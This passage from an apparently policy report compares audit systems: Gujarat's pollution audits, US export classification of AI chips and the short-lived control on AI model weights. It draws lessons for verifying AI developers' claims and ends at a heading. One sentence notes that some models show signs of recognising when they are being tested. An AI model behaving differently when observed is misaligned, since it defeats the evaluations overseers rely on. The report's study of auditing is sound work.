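3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced "backchecks" on a random 20% of readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same places. Half of these visits took place within ten days of the audit.
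4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the colleges to plants still under the old rules, without telling the auditors. This let them measure false reporting in both groups.

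### Why the readings sat just below the limit

The pattern was clearest for suspended particulate matter, the fine particles in boiler smoke, for which the legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old rules, auditors reported 93% of plants as within the limit, and 73% of their readings fell between 75% and 100% of it. In the backchecks, only 19% of readings fell in that range and 59% were above the limit.

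A reading just under the limit shows a plant as compliant without drawing the attention that a very low reading might. Duflo and colleagues considered whether honest readings could also cluster there, either because plants cut pollution only as far as the law requires or because the regulator set the limit where most plants could just meet it. In either case, the backchecks would also have clustered just under the limit, and they did not.

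The backchecks also found more very low readings than the auditors had reported, so the auditors had made some clean plants look dirtier than they were. This is consistent with auditors writing down a safe number to avoid the cost of measuring, which would make their reports unreliable even for plants with nothing to hide.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules reported 84.5% of readings as within the limit, while the backchecks found 55.7%. At least 288 of every 845 readings reported as compliant, or 34%, must therefore have been wrong. The same calculation for the new system gives 8%. The figure for Norway's self-audits is also 34%, but that is a share of firms rather than readings, and the match is a coincidence.

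| System | Compliant, according to independent visits | Compliant, as reported | Minimum share of clean reports that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, plant chooses and pays the auditor | 55.7% of readings | 84.5% | 34% |
| Gujarat, new system | 61.5% of readings | 66.9% | 8% |
| Norway, firm audits itself | 46% of firms | 70% | 34% |

These are minimum figures because they are based on the assumption that the independent visits were correct and that nobody reported a violation that did not exist. They show that a clean report had some value in all three systems. In Norway, for example, it lowered the chance that a firm was breaking the rules from 54% to about 34%. But under Gujarat's old rules, about a third of the clean readings were wrong even with an outside auditor.

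### Which changes made auditors honest

The new system reduced the excess of false compliance reports by 81%, from 28.8 percentage points to 5.4, but did not end false reporting. For particulate matter, 39% of the auditors' readings under the new system still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the backchecks.

Nine audit firms worked under both sets of rules in 2009, and 15 did so in 2010. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's readings under the two sets of rules and found them 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance under the new rules. The same firms were reporting more honestly on one group of plants while still giving lenient reports on the other, so the result is not explained by better auditors choosing to join the new system.

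The trial cannot show how much each of the four changes contributed, because every plant in the new system received all of them. Weaker evidence suggests that the checks and the accuracy pay mattered. Reported pollution in the new system jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when accuracy pay began, although other things could have changed at the same time. Auditors also reported more accurately at plants under the old rules when one of their readings had recently been backchecked, perhaps because they realised they could be checked there too.

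The parts probably also depend on each other. Without checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still invent the readings, or pass some of the money to the plant. With checks but no random assignment, lenient auditors would still win customers. Duflo and colleagues base both arguments on economic reasoning, and their trial was too small to test the parts separately.

### Whether honest reports reduced pollution

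About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups, including those that had never filed an audit report. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. The reduction was mainly in water pollution, with no clear change in air pollution. The estimate is sensitive to a few very dirty plants under the old rules. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11, although Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

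The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants, most of which stayed above the limit. Those plants probably cleaned up because an honest report was likely to bring a severe penalty. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases when a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% when it was less than one and a half times the limit.

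Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant, including the plants' spending on pollution control, and produced cleaner air and water worth about $7,300 per plant. The trial lasted only two years, and over a longer period the backcheckers might have begun to collude with the auditors. In any one year, between a quarter and just over a third of the plants filed no audit.

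### Whether people notice what a seller leaves out

Developers often leave information out instead of making false statements. Economic theory predicts that this will not help them if buyers assume the worst, but whether buyers learn to assume this may depend on feedback. Suppose a product's quality is a whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely. The seller can reveal the number or stay silent but cannot lie, and wants the buyer to guess as high as possible.

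A buyer who infers nothing from a seller's silence will guess 3, the average. Sellers with a 1 or a 2 then do better by staying silent, and the buyer overrates them by 1.5 points on average. If the buyer sees the true number after each round, the guess for silent sellers should fall towards 1.5, and the unravelling that Grossman described can begin. Without that feedback, the buyer has no reason to revise the first guess.

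In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested the prediction with a simple laboratory game between senders, who hold private information, and receivers, who must act without it. Senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and their expectations were accurate on average. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not skeptical enough about what senders had left out, so withholding bad news was a sensible response.

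This result is discouraging for AI because those who rely on developers' statements get little feedback on the most important dangers. However, regulators and insurers may be warier than participants in a simple game.

Outside laboratory experiments, too, large companies seem to face little penalty for silence. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, found that most do not publicly acknowledge any. Outsiders therefore cannot distinguish a company that manages its risks quietly from one that ignores them. The study also argues that companies that disclose risks get little credit and may attract criticism, which is the opposite of what the theory requires.

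*When Life Gives You AI*, the closest recent experiment on AI itself, studied buyers. Participants did three kinds of task, such as spotting fake hotel reviews, and could hand each decision to one of ten AI systems. The researchers varied how many of the systems were poor and how much information participants had about them. Participants given no information about the systems used AI too little when most were good and too much when many were bad, and they learned only slowly from experience.

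Showing participants each system's accuracy, but not the quality of its training data, helped them avoid bad systems. The gain was large enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems, though it shrank when most systems were bad. Participants in another group saw both measures but still delegated only about 58% of their decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time, and so earned about 20% less than they could have.

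People can therefore benefit from an incomplete disclosure and still decide badly with a complete one. But the experimenters decided what participants saw, so no seller could hide or distort anything. No published trial seems to have randomly varied how AI developers report on themselves, or who chooses and pays their auditors.

### How far these results apply to AI developers

The payment problem applies most directly to AI. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) notes that in most third-party audits of algorithms today, the company under audit pays the auditor, as the plants did in Gujarat. Rules about professional conduct may not be enough to fix this. Brundage and colleagues recommend measures including cooling-off periods for staff who move between auditors and developers, and a ban on lead auditors holding equity in the company they audit. These rules address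 real conflicts, but Gujarat's rules on certification and rotation did not keep reports honest while plants could choose a lenient auditor.

The biggest difference between the Gujarat audits and AI evaluations is measurement. Gujarat's auditors and backcheckers measured the same pollutants with the same technology and procedures, so a large gap between their readings usually meant that one was wrong. But there is no agreed unit for a model's ability to help someone build a weapon, and two honest evaluators can reach different results because one wrote better prompts, gave the model better tools or spent longer on the test.

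This makes Gujarat's accuracy-based pay hard to copy in AI audits. Gujarat could reward auditors for matching the backchecks because the backchecks were reliable. If an AI auditor's fee depended on agreeing with a second evaluator, the auditor's safest strategy would be to use the methods the second evaluator was likely to use, and both might then miss the same danger.

Repeat checks would work better for narrower statements, such as a score on a fixed benchmark or the share of harmful requests that a model refuses. AI tests are also easier to repeat than factory inspections, because a factory's emissions change from day to day, whereas an evaluator with the same weights, settings and prompts can rerun a test under almost identical conditions. In both fields, test results may not reflect normal behaviour. Gujarat's plants knew when the auditor was coming and could run their filters that day,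 and some models show signs of recognising that they are being tested.

The number of firms also matters. The researchers could detect the cluster below the limit because they had readings from hundreds of plants. If five frontier developers each released three major models a year, a 20% sample would mean three repeat checks, far too few to reveal a pattern of shading. But a regulator could check all 15 releases, which would have been much harder with every factory in Gujarat.

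Random assignment offers less protection when there are few auditors. Forty-two audit firms took part in Gujarat in 2009, and more wanted to join the new system than were needed. A small group of AI evaluators would meet the same developers repeatedly and might hesitate to offend them. Brundage and colleagues also note that many experts on frontier AI own shares in the developers. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors in concentrated markets have more reason to protect their reputations, but add that recent American history shows this is not enough without oversight. They also suggest assigning auditors for more than a year when a client takes time to understand, as a frontier developer surely would.

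Norway's error rate is a poor guide to how often a particular AI developer would be wrong. Most of the importers were little-known firms, the agency had barely enforced the rules, and some importers may not have known what was in their products. A frontier developer has expert staff and gets far more public attention, so it is less likely to overlook its legal duties, but it may be just as unsure about what its product contains.

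## Export records: controlled goods sold as uncontrolled, and rules that stopped taking the seller's word

Exporters who classify their own goods are much like the Norwegian importers who audited themselves. They know the product best, but the classification affects their costs. The United States has relied on exporters' own classifications for decades, and enforcement cases show some of the ways they fail. Since 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has stopped accepting them for many advanced chips. It first told manufacturers to presume that a chip is controlled, and later required a laboratory test for certain sales to China.

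### How an exporter classifies a chip

AI chips are a good example because their classification depends on a few numbers. The main entry for them on the US control list is ECCN 3A090, whose thresholds appear in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). An exporter would go through roughly these steps:

1. It decides whether the item falls under the Commerce Department's rules or, if it is military, the State Department's.
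2. It looks for list entries that might describe the item. For a processor built for AI, that means 3A090.
3. It calculates the chip's "total processing performance", or TPP. This is the number of operations the chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each input. A chip that performs 200 trillion 16-bit operations a second has a TPP of 200 × 16 = 3,200.
4. It divides the TPP by the area of the chip's logic circuits in square millimetres, which gives the "performance density". If the area is 500 square millimetres, the density is 6.4.
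5. It compares both numbers with the thresholds. The stricter part of the entry, 3A090.a, covers any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, and any chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. The chip in this example therefore falls under 3A090.a.
6. If no entry on the list fits, the item is EAR99. In either case, the exporter then checks whether this particular sale needs a licence.

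A small error in a chip's stated area can change its classification. At the same speed, a chip with an area of 541 square millimetres has a density just under 5.92 and falls into the milder category 3A090.b, so an exporter that overstated the area by about 8% would put the chip in the wrong category. Marketing also matters, because a chip with a TPP below 4,800 falls outside both categories if the company neither designs nor markets it for data centres.

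The speed in step 3 is a theoretical maximum, which BIS takes to be the highest figure the manufacturer claims in its literature, so the legal test begins with another statement by the seller.

### Asking for a ruling

An exporter that is unsure can ask BIS for an official classification, but the ruling doesn't protect an exporter that described its product incorrectly. And a firm that is confident in the wrong classification has no reason to ask for a ruling.

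Official rulings can be wrong too. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found in *Export Controls* (2002) that companies are responsible for working out which department controls their product and what the requirements are. When companies asked the Commerce Department, it wrongly classified some military items as dual-use because it rarely consulted the State and Defense departments first. That finding is more than twenty years old and is weak evidence of the quality of rulings today, but it shows that a government check can fail if the people doing it lack the right expertise.

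Other parties to a sale are even less able to check. The buyer has the product but little reason to question its status, since a stricter classification might stop the sale. A carrier has more reason to check, because it can be liable for moving goods illegally, but it sees only a closed box, an invoice and a classification code. Opening the box would seldom help, because a processor's casing doesn't show its TPP, and a laser's control status can depend on its wavelength, power and pulse length.

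Outsiders can more easily check who is buying, because they can spot a suspicious customer without understanding the chip. BIS wrote a vetting form for foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs. Its questions include whether a freight forwarder is listed as the final destination and whether anyone appears to be overpaying.

### Mistakes, disputes and lies

The laser company Photonics sent 25 controlled lasers to China as EAR99 goods. BIS fined it $350,000 but suspended $300,000, leaving $50,000 to pay, or $2,000 per laser. BIS can impose a civil penalty without proving intent, so the penalty alone does not show whether Photonics misread the control list or ignored it.

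A small penalty makes sense for an honest mistake, but it would do little to deter a dishonest firm. Suppose such a firm made $10,000 (an invented figure) on each of 25 lasers and kept the $250,000 profit if caught. A $50,000 payment would leave it $200,000 better off even if it were certain to be caught. If it had to pay the full $350,000, cheating would lose money on average once the chance of detection passed 71%.

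In 2021 Keysight, which makes electronic test equipment, agreed to pay $6.6 million to settle State Department allegations that it had exported software without the required licences to countries including China and Russia. The software simulates the radar and other signals used in electronic warfare. Keysight had treated it as falling under the Commerce Department's rules, while the State Department considered it military. An engineer could describe the software accurately and still put it in the wrong legal category, because the disagreement was over what the law covered.

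Smuggling cases leave less doubt about intent. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced a series of cases over the smuggling of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips to China. Prosecutors alleged that workers in American warehouses had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company, and that shipping documents described the processors as generic computer parts. A Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a related case involving at least $160 million worth of chips. In cases like this, the proof of deceit comes from conduct such as relabeling, because a wrong declaration alone could result from misreading a control list.

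### The chips that TSMC made for Sophgo

In a larger case, the customer misled the manufacturer. In August 2026 the chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026) wrote to BIS about orders from Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, to TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry. According to the letter, TSMC made about $500 million worth of wafers that Sophgo had ordered as if for its own products. Millions of the dies (the pieces of silicon cut from a wafer) ended up with Huawei, which has been under strict US export restrictions since 2020. The letter takes these figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis and calls Sophgo a front company for Huawei. Sophgo denied in 2024 doing any business with Huawei.

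In October 2024 TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart to see how they were made, found a die manufactured by TSMC in Huawei's Ascend AI processors. The discovery came from examining the product rather than the paperwork, after TSMC had already delivered the dies. TSMC now faces a possible penalty of $1 billion, and US law allows up to twice the value of an illegal transaction.

TSMC had made the dies itself but could not easily have checked how the finished processors would perform. BIS says that contracts may prohibit a foundry from analysing a customer's design file, and that performance is hard to judge from the file anyway. It adds that the customer may have another company package the dies, which puts one or more of them into a finished component, and that two dies that are each below the performance threshold can exceed it together. A cloud company that hosts another firm's AI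 model is in a similar position.

In 2023, BIS had published a "red flag" to help foundries. If a product had more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory used in AI processors, it probably needed a licence, and the foundry had to make further enquiries whatever the customer claimed. BIS later concluded that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could also exceed the performance threshold. The red flag did not cover those chips, and a customer who knew the transistor limit could design a chip to stay below it.

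### How often exporters get it wrong

Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry has attributed about half of export violations to classification errors. This suggests that classification is one of the weakest points in a system that relies on the exporter, but a share of known violations cannot show how often classifications are wrong. For example, 100 classification errors among 200 recorded violations in a year would mean an error rate of at least 0.1% if exporters made 100,000 classifications, and at least 2% if they made 5,000. Enforcement agencies do not normally know how many classifications exporters make, because an exporter that labels its goods uncontrolled does not need to apply for a licence.

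Enforcement records may also make deceit look rarer than it is, because honest firms sometimes find and report their own mistakes, and dishonest firms hide their deliberate misclassifications. If exporters made 1,000 accidental and 1,000 deliberate misclassifications, and the authorities learned of 20% of the accidental ones and 2% of the deliberate ones, the record would contain 200 accidental cases and 20 deliberate ones. About 91% of the recorded cases would be accidental, compared with half of all cases.

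The bias can also run the other way, because prosecutors choose cases that they can prove and that seem serious, so a collection of criminal convictions will contain hardly any honest mistakes. Settlements are also hard to interpret, because a firm may settle to avoid the cost of a dispute, and the public may never see the evidence of what its staff believed. The Photonics, Keysight and Sophgo cases show that false or disputed classifications happen, and how, but they can't be used to estimate how often a typical exporter, let alone a typical AI developer, makes a false statement.

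### Measuring what nobody has caught

Economists can estimate misclassification without waiting for someone to be caught. *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion* (Raymond Fisman and Shang-Jin Wei, 2004) compared Hong Kong's record of its exports to China with China's record of its imports from Hong Kong. The two should roughly match for each type of product. Importers in China had a reason to understate heavily taxed goods, while exporters in Hong Kong had little reason to misstate them. Goods that appear in Hong Kong's record but not in China's are "missing imports".

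The method can detect misclassification. Suppose Hong Kong records exports of $100 million of a product taxed at 40% and $50 million of a similar product taxed at 20%, while China records imports of $70 million of the first and $80 million of the second. The totals agree at $150 million, but $30 million of goods seem to have moved into the category with the lower tax.

Fisman and Wei found that the gap between the records widened by about 3% for each additional percentage point of tax. The gap was wider when similar products carried a lower tax, as one would expect if importers were declaring highly taxed goods as those products. Importers also appeared to understate the value of their goods.

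The method helps separate error from deceit across a whole market, but not for any one shipment. Clerks make mistakes at all tax rates, and there is no obvious reason for them to make more, always in the importer's favour, as the tax rises. A gap that grows with the reward for lying is therefore evidence of lying. Part of the gap may have other causes, such as goods changing hands on the way or the two customs services recording trade differently, but these would have to rise with the tax rate to explain the result.

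This would be difficult to apply to export controls because foreign customs services do not record the US control classification of imports, and one customs code can cover both controlled and uncontrolled versions of a product. Smugglers may also send goods through a third country. The method needs a second record of the same thing, kept by someone without the seller's incentives. For AI models, outside reruns of a developer's tests could supply one. If the developer's scores fell further below the outsiders' scores whenever a higher score would trigger costly safeguards, that would be stronger evidence of bias than a few scattered disagreements. Detecting such a pattern would take many more models than the leading developers now release in a year.

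### A presumption that the chip is controlled

BIS issued its foundry rule in January 2025 to address the weakness that the Sophgo orders had exposed. Until then, a foundry could generally accept a customer's classification unless something looked suspicious. Under the rule, a foundry or packaging company that wants to export an advanced logic chip must presume that the chip falls under 3A090.a and is meant for data centres. A chip counts as advanced if the factory used a 16/14-nanometre or newer process, or non-planar (three-dimensional) transistors. A foundry knows which process it used, so it can apply this part of the rule without asking the customer.

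The presumption puts the burden of proof on the seller's side. Without acceptable evidence, the foundry must treat the chip as controlled and follow the licensing rules. The customer's word is no longer enough unless the customer belongs to a group that BIS trusts. The 2025 version of the rule allowed three ways to rebut the presumption.

| Who vouches for the chip | What they must state | Why BIS accepts it |
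|---|---|---|
| An approved or authorised designer | The chip's TPP and performance density are below the 3A090.a thresholds | The government has vetted the designer, or the designer is based in a trusted country and its sales are reported to BIS |
| The foundry, if it packages the chip itself outside China and other embargoed places | The finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors | The foundry sees the finished product |
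| An approved packaging company | The finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors | The government has vetted the company, which sees the finished product |

The first route still relies on self-assessment, because BIS checks the designer's history and then accepts what the designer says about its own chips. The first list of approved designers had 33 names, including Nvidia, Apple and Tesla. An interagency committee reviews applicants' compliance with export controls, ownership and ties to other companies, and considers whether an inspection is necessary. Approved companies must report significant changes, and the government can remove them from the list.

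Authorised designers undergo less scrutiny. They qualify if they have their headquarters in Taiwan or in a country that BIS groups with close partners, have no parent company in China or another embargoed country, and agree to supply information that the foundry passes on to BIS every quarter. BIS reasons that companies in these places are less likely to lie about their chips. That may be true on average, but it doesn't verify what any one company says. This easier route was due to narrow in April 2026, but BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to 31 December 2026. After that, a designer must have applied for approved status, and the application keeps it authorised for only 180 days.

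The other two routes replace the customer's claim about performance with a transistor count that someone else can work out. Transistor count is a crude measure of computing power, since the same number of transistors can do very different work. BIS chose it because foundries and packagers can establish it between them, and because BIS considers a package with fewer than 30 billion transistors very unlikely to be an advanced AI chip. Because the measure is crude, it also catches large chips with no connection to AI, whose makers then need another way to rebut the presumption.

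### Two dies in one package

A quick way to estimate the transistor count is to multiply the area of the die by the number of transistors the manufacturing process can fit into each square millimetre. This usually overestimates the count, because designers do not fill every part of a die as densely as possible, so a result below the limit is safe to rely on. In a borderline case, the foundry or packager can get a closer estimate by running standard design software on the layout file, which describes the circuits on the die.

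Suppose a process fits 100 million transistors into a square millimetre and a customer orders dies of 180 square millimetres. The quick estimate is 18 billion transistors per die. A foundry that looked at only one die would find it well below the limit of 30 billion and the old red flag of 50 billion. But if the customer plans to put two dies in one package, the estimate for the finished product is 36 billion.

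| Method | One die | Two dies in one package | Does the count rebut the presumption for the package? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area × density | 18 billion | 36 billion | No |
| Layout file | 14 billion | 28 billion | Yes |

In the second row, the layout file shows that each die contains 14 billion transistors, so the pair is under the limit. An approved packager could attest to 28 billion, and the foundry could treat the chip as uncontrolled. If BIS had not approved the packager, the foundry could not use either figure, because nobody BIS trusts would have seen the finished package, and it would need evidence from an approved or authorised designer.

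For packages without high-bandwidth memory, the limit also rises to 35 billion transistors for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. The quick estimate of 36 billion would still be over the limit in 2027, but under it in 2029 if the package had no such memory.

### Why BIS closed two of the routes

In November 2026, BIS stopped letting foundries and approved packagers rebut the presumption by counting transistors for many designers. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the change applies to designers that are located, or have an ultimate parent headquartered, in certain countries, including China, Russia, Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. These designers must now generally be approved or authorised themselves. In the example above, a count of 28 billion, even if accurate, would no longer free the chip from control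 if the customer were an unapproved company in Singapore.

The reason seems to be that an accurate count could still mislead. The Korean journalist 이 (2026) wrote in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* that the aim was to stop Chinese-backed shell companies in South-East Asia from splitting a design into pieces that each stay below the transistor limit. The packager could then tell the truth about every package while the customer still obtained the computing power the rule was meant to restrict. The same can happen with any fixed threshold, including those that AI developers use for dangerous capabilities. An auditor who confirms that a score is below the threshold has confirmed only the score, and a company that knows the threshold can design its product to stay under it.

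Under the narrower rule, a truthful company may lose business because it has not yet been vetted. 이 reported that small chip designers without approved status had been the main users of the transistor-count routes, and that six Korean companies were among the 24 approved packagers that could vouch for them. The November rule also requires a licence, whatever the destination, when a foundry or packager exports a 3A090.a chip for a designer that is neither approved nor authorised. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) warns that advanced-chip designers with headquarters in countries such as Israel cannot become authorised, so those without approval face immediate disruption.

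The rule also settled a doubt about whether the presumption was still in force. The presumption depended on a worldwide licence requirement that first appeared in the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS said in May 2025 it would not enforce. The House Select Committee on China warned in August 2026 that foundries could take this to mean they no longer had to follow the foundry rule either, though it knew of none that had stopped. For 18 months, a check that BIS considered essential depended partly on the industry's willingness to read an unclear rule strictly. The November rule formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on AI model weights, and gave the requirement for foundries its own legal basis.

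Another part of the November rule restricts the sale of advanced chips to foreign data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that a seller must obtain information about how the data centre screens its customers, including who owns them. If the data centre refuses or is unable to give enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller can resolve the doubt before going ahead. The seller must therefore assume the worst about a customer that withholds information. Grossman's buyers do this without being required to, but many of the people in Jin and colleagues' experiment did not.

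### A laboratory test for chips going to China

BIS went further for one group of chips and required outside testing. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January, covers exports from the United States to China and Macau of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. BIS previously applied a presumption of refusal to these licences. It now considers them case by case if the exporter meets a list of conditions, including a review of every shipment by an independent laboratory before it leaves the United States.

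The laboratory must meet these requirements:

- It has its headquarters in the United States and is not under the control of a company from China, Macau or another embargoed country. It must also carry out the tests in the United States.
- It has no ownership or financial stake in the exporter, the final recipient or any other party to the deal, and gains nothing from the export except its testing fee.
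- It has the expertise to confirm the chip's TPP, its memory bandwidth and capacity, and the speed of its connections to other chips. None of these may exceed the figures in the licence application.

The laboratory can choose a representative sample from each batch instead of testing every chip, which prevents the exporter from handing over a few specially prepared ones. The exporter must submit the laboratory's certificate to BIS before shipping. The application must also explain any changes to the chip model's specifications since its launch, which makes it harder to sell an altered chip under a familiar name.

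Sampling detects some problems more reliably than others. The table shows the chance of finding at least one faulty chip in a random sample from a large batch, assuming the test makes no mistakes.

| Share of the batch that exceeds the stated figures | 10 chips tested | 50 chips tested | 300 chips tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 95% |
| 10% | 65% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| All chips | 100% | 100% | 100% |

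Testing one chip is enough to reveal that a manufacturer has misstated the performance of a whole chip model, but a small sample will probably miss a few more powerful chips hidden in a large shipment. BIS does not set a sample size or test method, so the strength of the check depends largely on the laboratory.

The test method could matter for chips near the limit. According to the National Law Review, the MI325X has a TPP of about 20,919, only 0.4% below the ceiling of 21,000. Chips running real calculations normally fall short of their theoretical maximum, so a laboratory that measured only the speed achieved in a test might pass a chip whose true maximum was over the ceiling. To confirm the maximum, the laboratory would probably also need design information from the manufacturer, which would make the test less independent.

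The rule has stronger conflict-of-interest requirements than the old audit system in Gujarat but keeps its main weakness, which is that the exporter can choose its laboratory and presumably pays the fee, with no random assignment or central pool of money. BIS has two ways to keep laboratories honest. It says it will routinely check parts of what exporters certify, by whatever methods it thinks fit, and it can disqualify a laboratory at any time for any reason. Disqualification also suspends the easier licensing policy for every exporter using that laboratory until the exporter finds another, so exporters have a reason to avoid laboratories with doubtful reputations. How well this works will depend on how often BIS actually repeats a test.

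Laboratory testing also covers only part of what the exporter declares. The application contains nine sets of certifications. Exporters must state, among other things, that the sale will not delay orders from American customers, that the computing power they send to China and Macau will be no more than half of what they have shipped to US customers for the same product, and that the recipient will keep out military users. Testing a chip cannot verify any of these statements, so BIS must rely on the exporter's supporting data. For the recipient's security and customer screening, BIS relies on information the exporter obtained from the recipient.

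BIS expected the new policy to lead to about 100 more licence applications a year. The certificates go to BIS, and the rule does not require BIS, the exporters or the laboratories to publish them. Outsiders therefore have no regular way to find out how many batches the laboratories have tested, how many chips they sampled or whether any batch has failed.

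## The export status of AI models from 2025 to 2026

TechInsights took a processor apart and could show that TSMC had made part of it. Nobody can determine an AI model's export status by examining the model in the same way. When BIS first put the weights of AI models on the control list, under ECCN 4E091, it made their status depend on the amount of computing used in training, which nobody can determine from the finished weights. BIS never enforced that entry. In June 2026, while the entry was still on the list, the Commerce Department used a private letter to place two Anthropic models under export control three days after their release. It withdrew the order 18 days later. BIS removed the entry in November 2026.

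### Counting the operations in a training run

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, created export control entry 4E091 in January 2025. The entry covered closed models (those with unpublished weights) trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. Exporting their weights to any destination would require a licence. BIS planned to refuse most applications unless the weights were going to one of 18 listed partners, such as Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom.

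BIS wanted to control the weights because anyone who has them can more easily remove the developer's safeguards, and because a thief can instantly copy them to anywhere in the world. It used the number of training operations as a proxy for capability, since more computing generally produces a more capable model if the design stays the same. It acknowledged that better measures might emerge later.

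The rule explained how to count. During training, a model processes text in small pieces called tokens. For each token it first makes a prediction, which takes one multiplication and one addition for every parameter (each of the numbers that make up the weights). Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations for each one. The total is therefore

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

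Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens takes 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, which is above the threshold. Training it on 30 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below it. The model reaches the threshold at about 33 trillion tokens.

A customer who held both sets of weights could count 500 billion parameters in each, but could not tell how many tokens each model was trained on. Running the models would not reveal this either, and the model trained on fewer tokens might score higher if its developer had used better data. A cloud company that rented out the training chips could estimate an upper limit on training compute from the hours used, and researchers are working on ways to prove training compute to outsiders, but the rule required neither. It expected cloud companies to ask certain foreign-owned customers whether they meant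 to export the finished weights, but the compute count came from the developer's own records.

### Exceptions that complicated the count

Developers often train a model partly on text written by another model. If more than 10% of the training operations used unpublished text from a single other model, the rule required the developer to also count the operations that model had used to write the text. If that model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to count the operations used to train it as well.

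Suppose that a closed model generated 4 trillion of the 30 trillion tokens in the example, or 13%. The closed model has 200 billion parameters and was trained on 25 trillion tokens, which took 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Generating the 4 trillion tokens took about 2 operations per parameter for each token, or 1.6 × 10²⁴. Adding both to the original 9 × 10²⁵ brings the total to 1.2 × 10²⁶.

| Training data for a model with 500 billion parameters | Operations that count | At or above the 4E091 threshold? |
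|---|---|---|
| 40 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
| 30 trillion tokens | 9 × 10²⁵ | No |
| 30 trillion tokens, 2 trillion of them from the other closed model | 9 × 10²⁵ | No |
| 30 trillion tokens, 4 trillion of them from the other closed model | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Yes |

A developer could therefore know its exact token count and still get the classification wrong, for instance if it bought data without knowing which model wrote it.

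Published weights were exempt. BIS judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for the time being, partly because the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones. A closed model built on published weights was also exempt unless the extra training exceeded a limit, which the official text stated inconsistently. The control list entry set the limit at 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25% of a reference figure, whichever was higher, but BIS's introduction to the rule gave the first number as 2 × 10²⁵. *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*, a Mondaq summary for exporters, gave 10²⁵ and 10%. The entry is the binding text, but an exporter who relied on the introduction or the summary could have applied for a licence it did not need.

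The reference figure was the number of operations that the most efficient published methods would need to match the best open model on a range of common benchmarks. Any closed model trained with fewer operations than this was exempt, even if it used more than 10²⁶. For example, if matching the best open model would take 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations, the model with 40 trillion tokens would no longer be controlled. The threshold would rise as open models improved.

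This exemption made classification a matter of judgement, because the reference figure is for a training run that may never have taken place. Honest experts could disagree about which benchmarks to use or which published method was most efficient. BIS let exporters classify their own models on this point if they relied on its guidance or on a technical opinion from the government's AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy. Otherwise, they could ask BIS for a ruling.

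### Eighteen months on the books

Commerce announced on 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply, that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, but the text stayed in the regulations. A year later, after a request from Senator Elizabeth Warren, the GAO concluded that the planned rescission was not yet a final action and that the rule was still in the federal code, as the law firm Pillsbury reported. The GAO also found that the instruction not to enforce the rule was itself a rule, which Commerce should have sent to Congress.

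During those 18 months, a developer with a model above the threshold could have said truthfully either that the regulations required an export licence or that BIS would not penalise it for exporting without one, but a customer needed to know both. A July 2026 guide for AI buyers on Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' articles, warned that Commerce could start enforcing the control without a new rule, a comment period or any notice.

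BIS removed 4E091 on 19 November 2026, along with a provision that extended it to weights produced abroad on chips subject to US export rules. BIS also deleted the definition of "model weights" from the regulations, according to Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*.

The entry's history shows that outsiders can be unable to check a model's classification even under a published, numerical rule, which should be the easiest kind to apply. It is not evidence that developers would have classified their models dishonestly, because BIS believed that no existing model met the threshold when it issued the rule, and it stopped enforcement before any developer had to comply.

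### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

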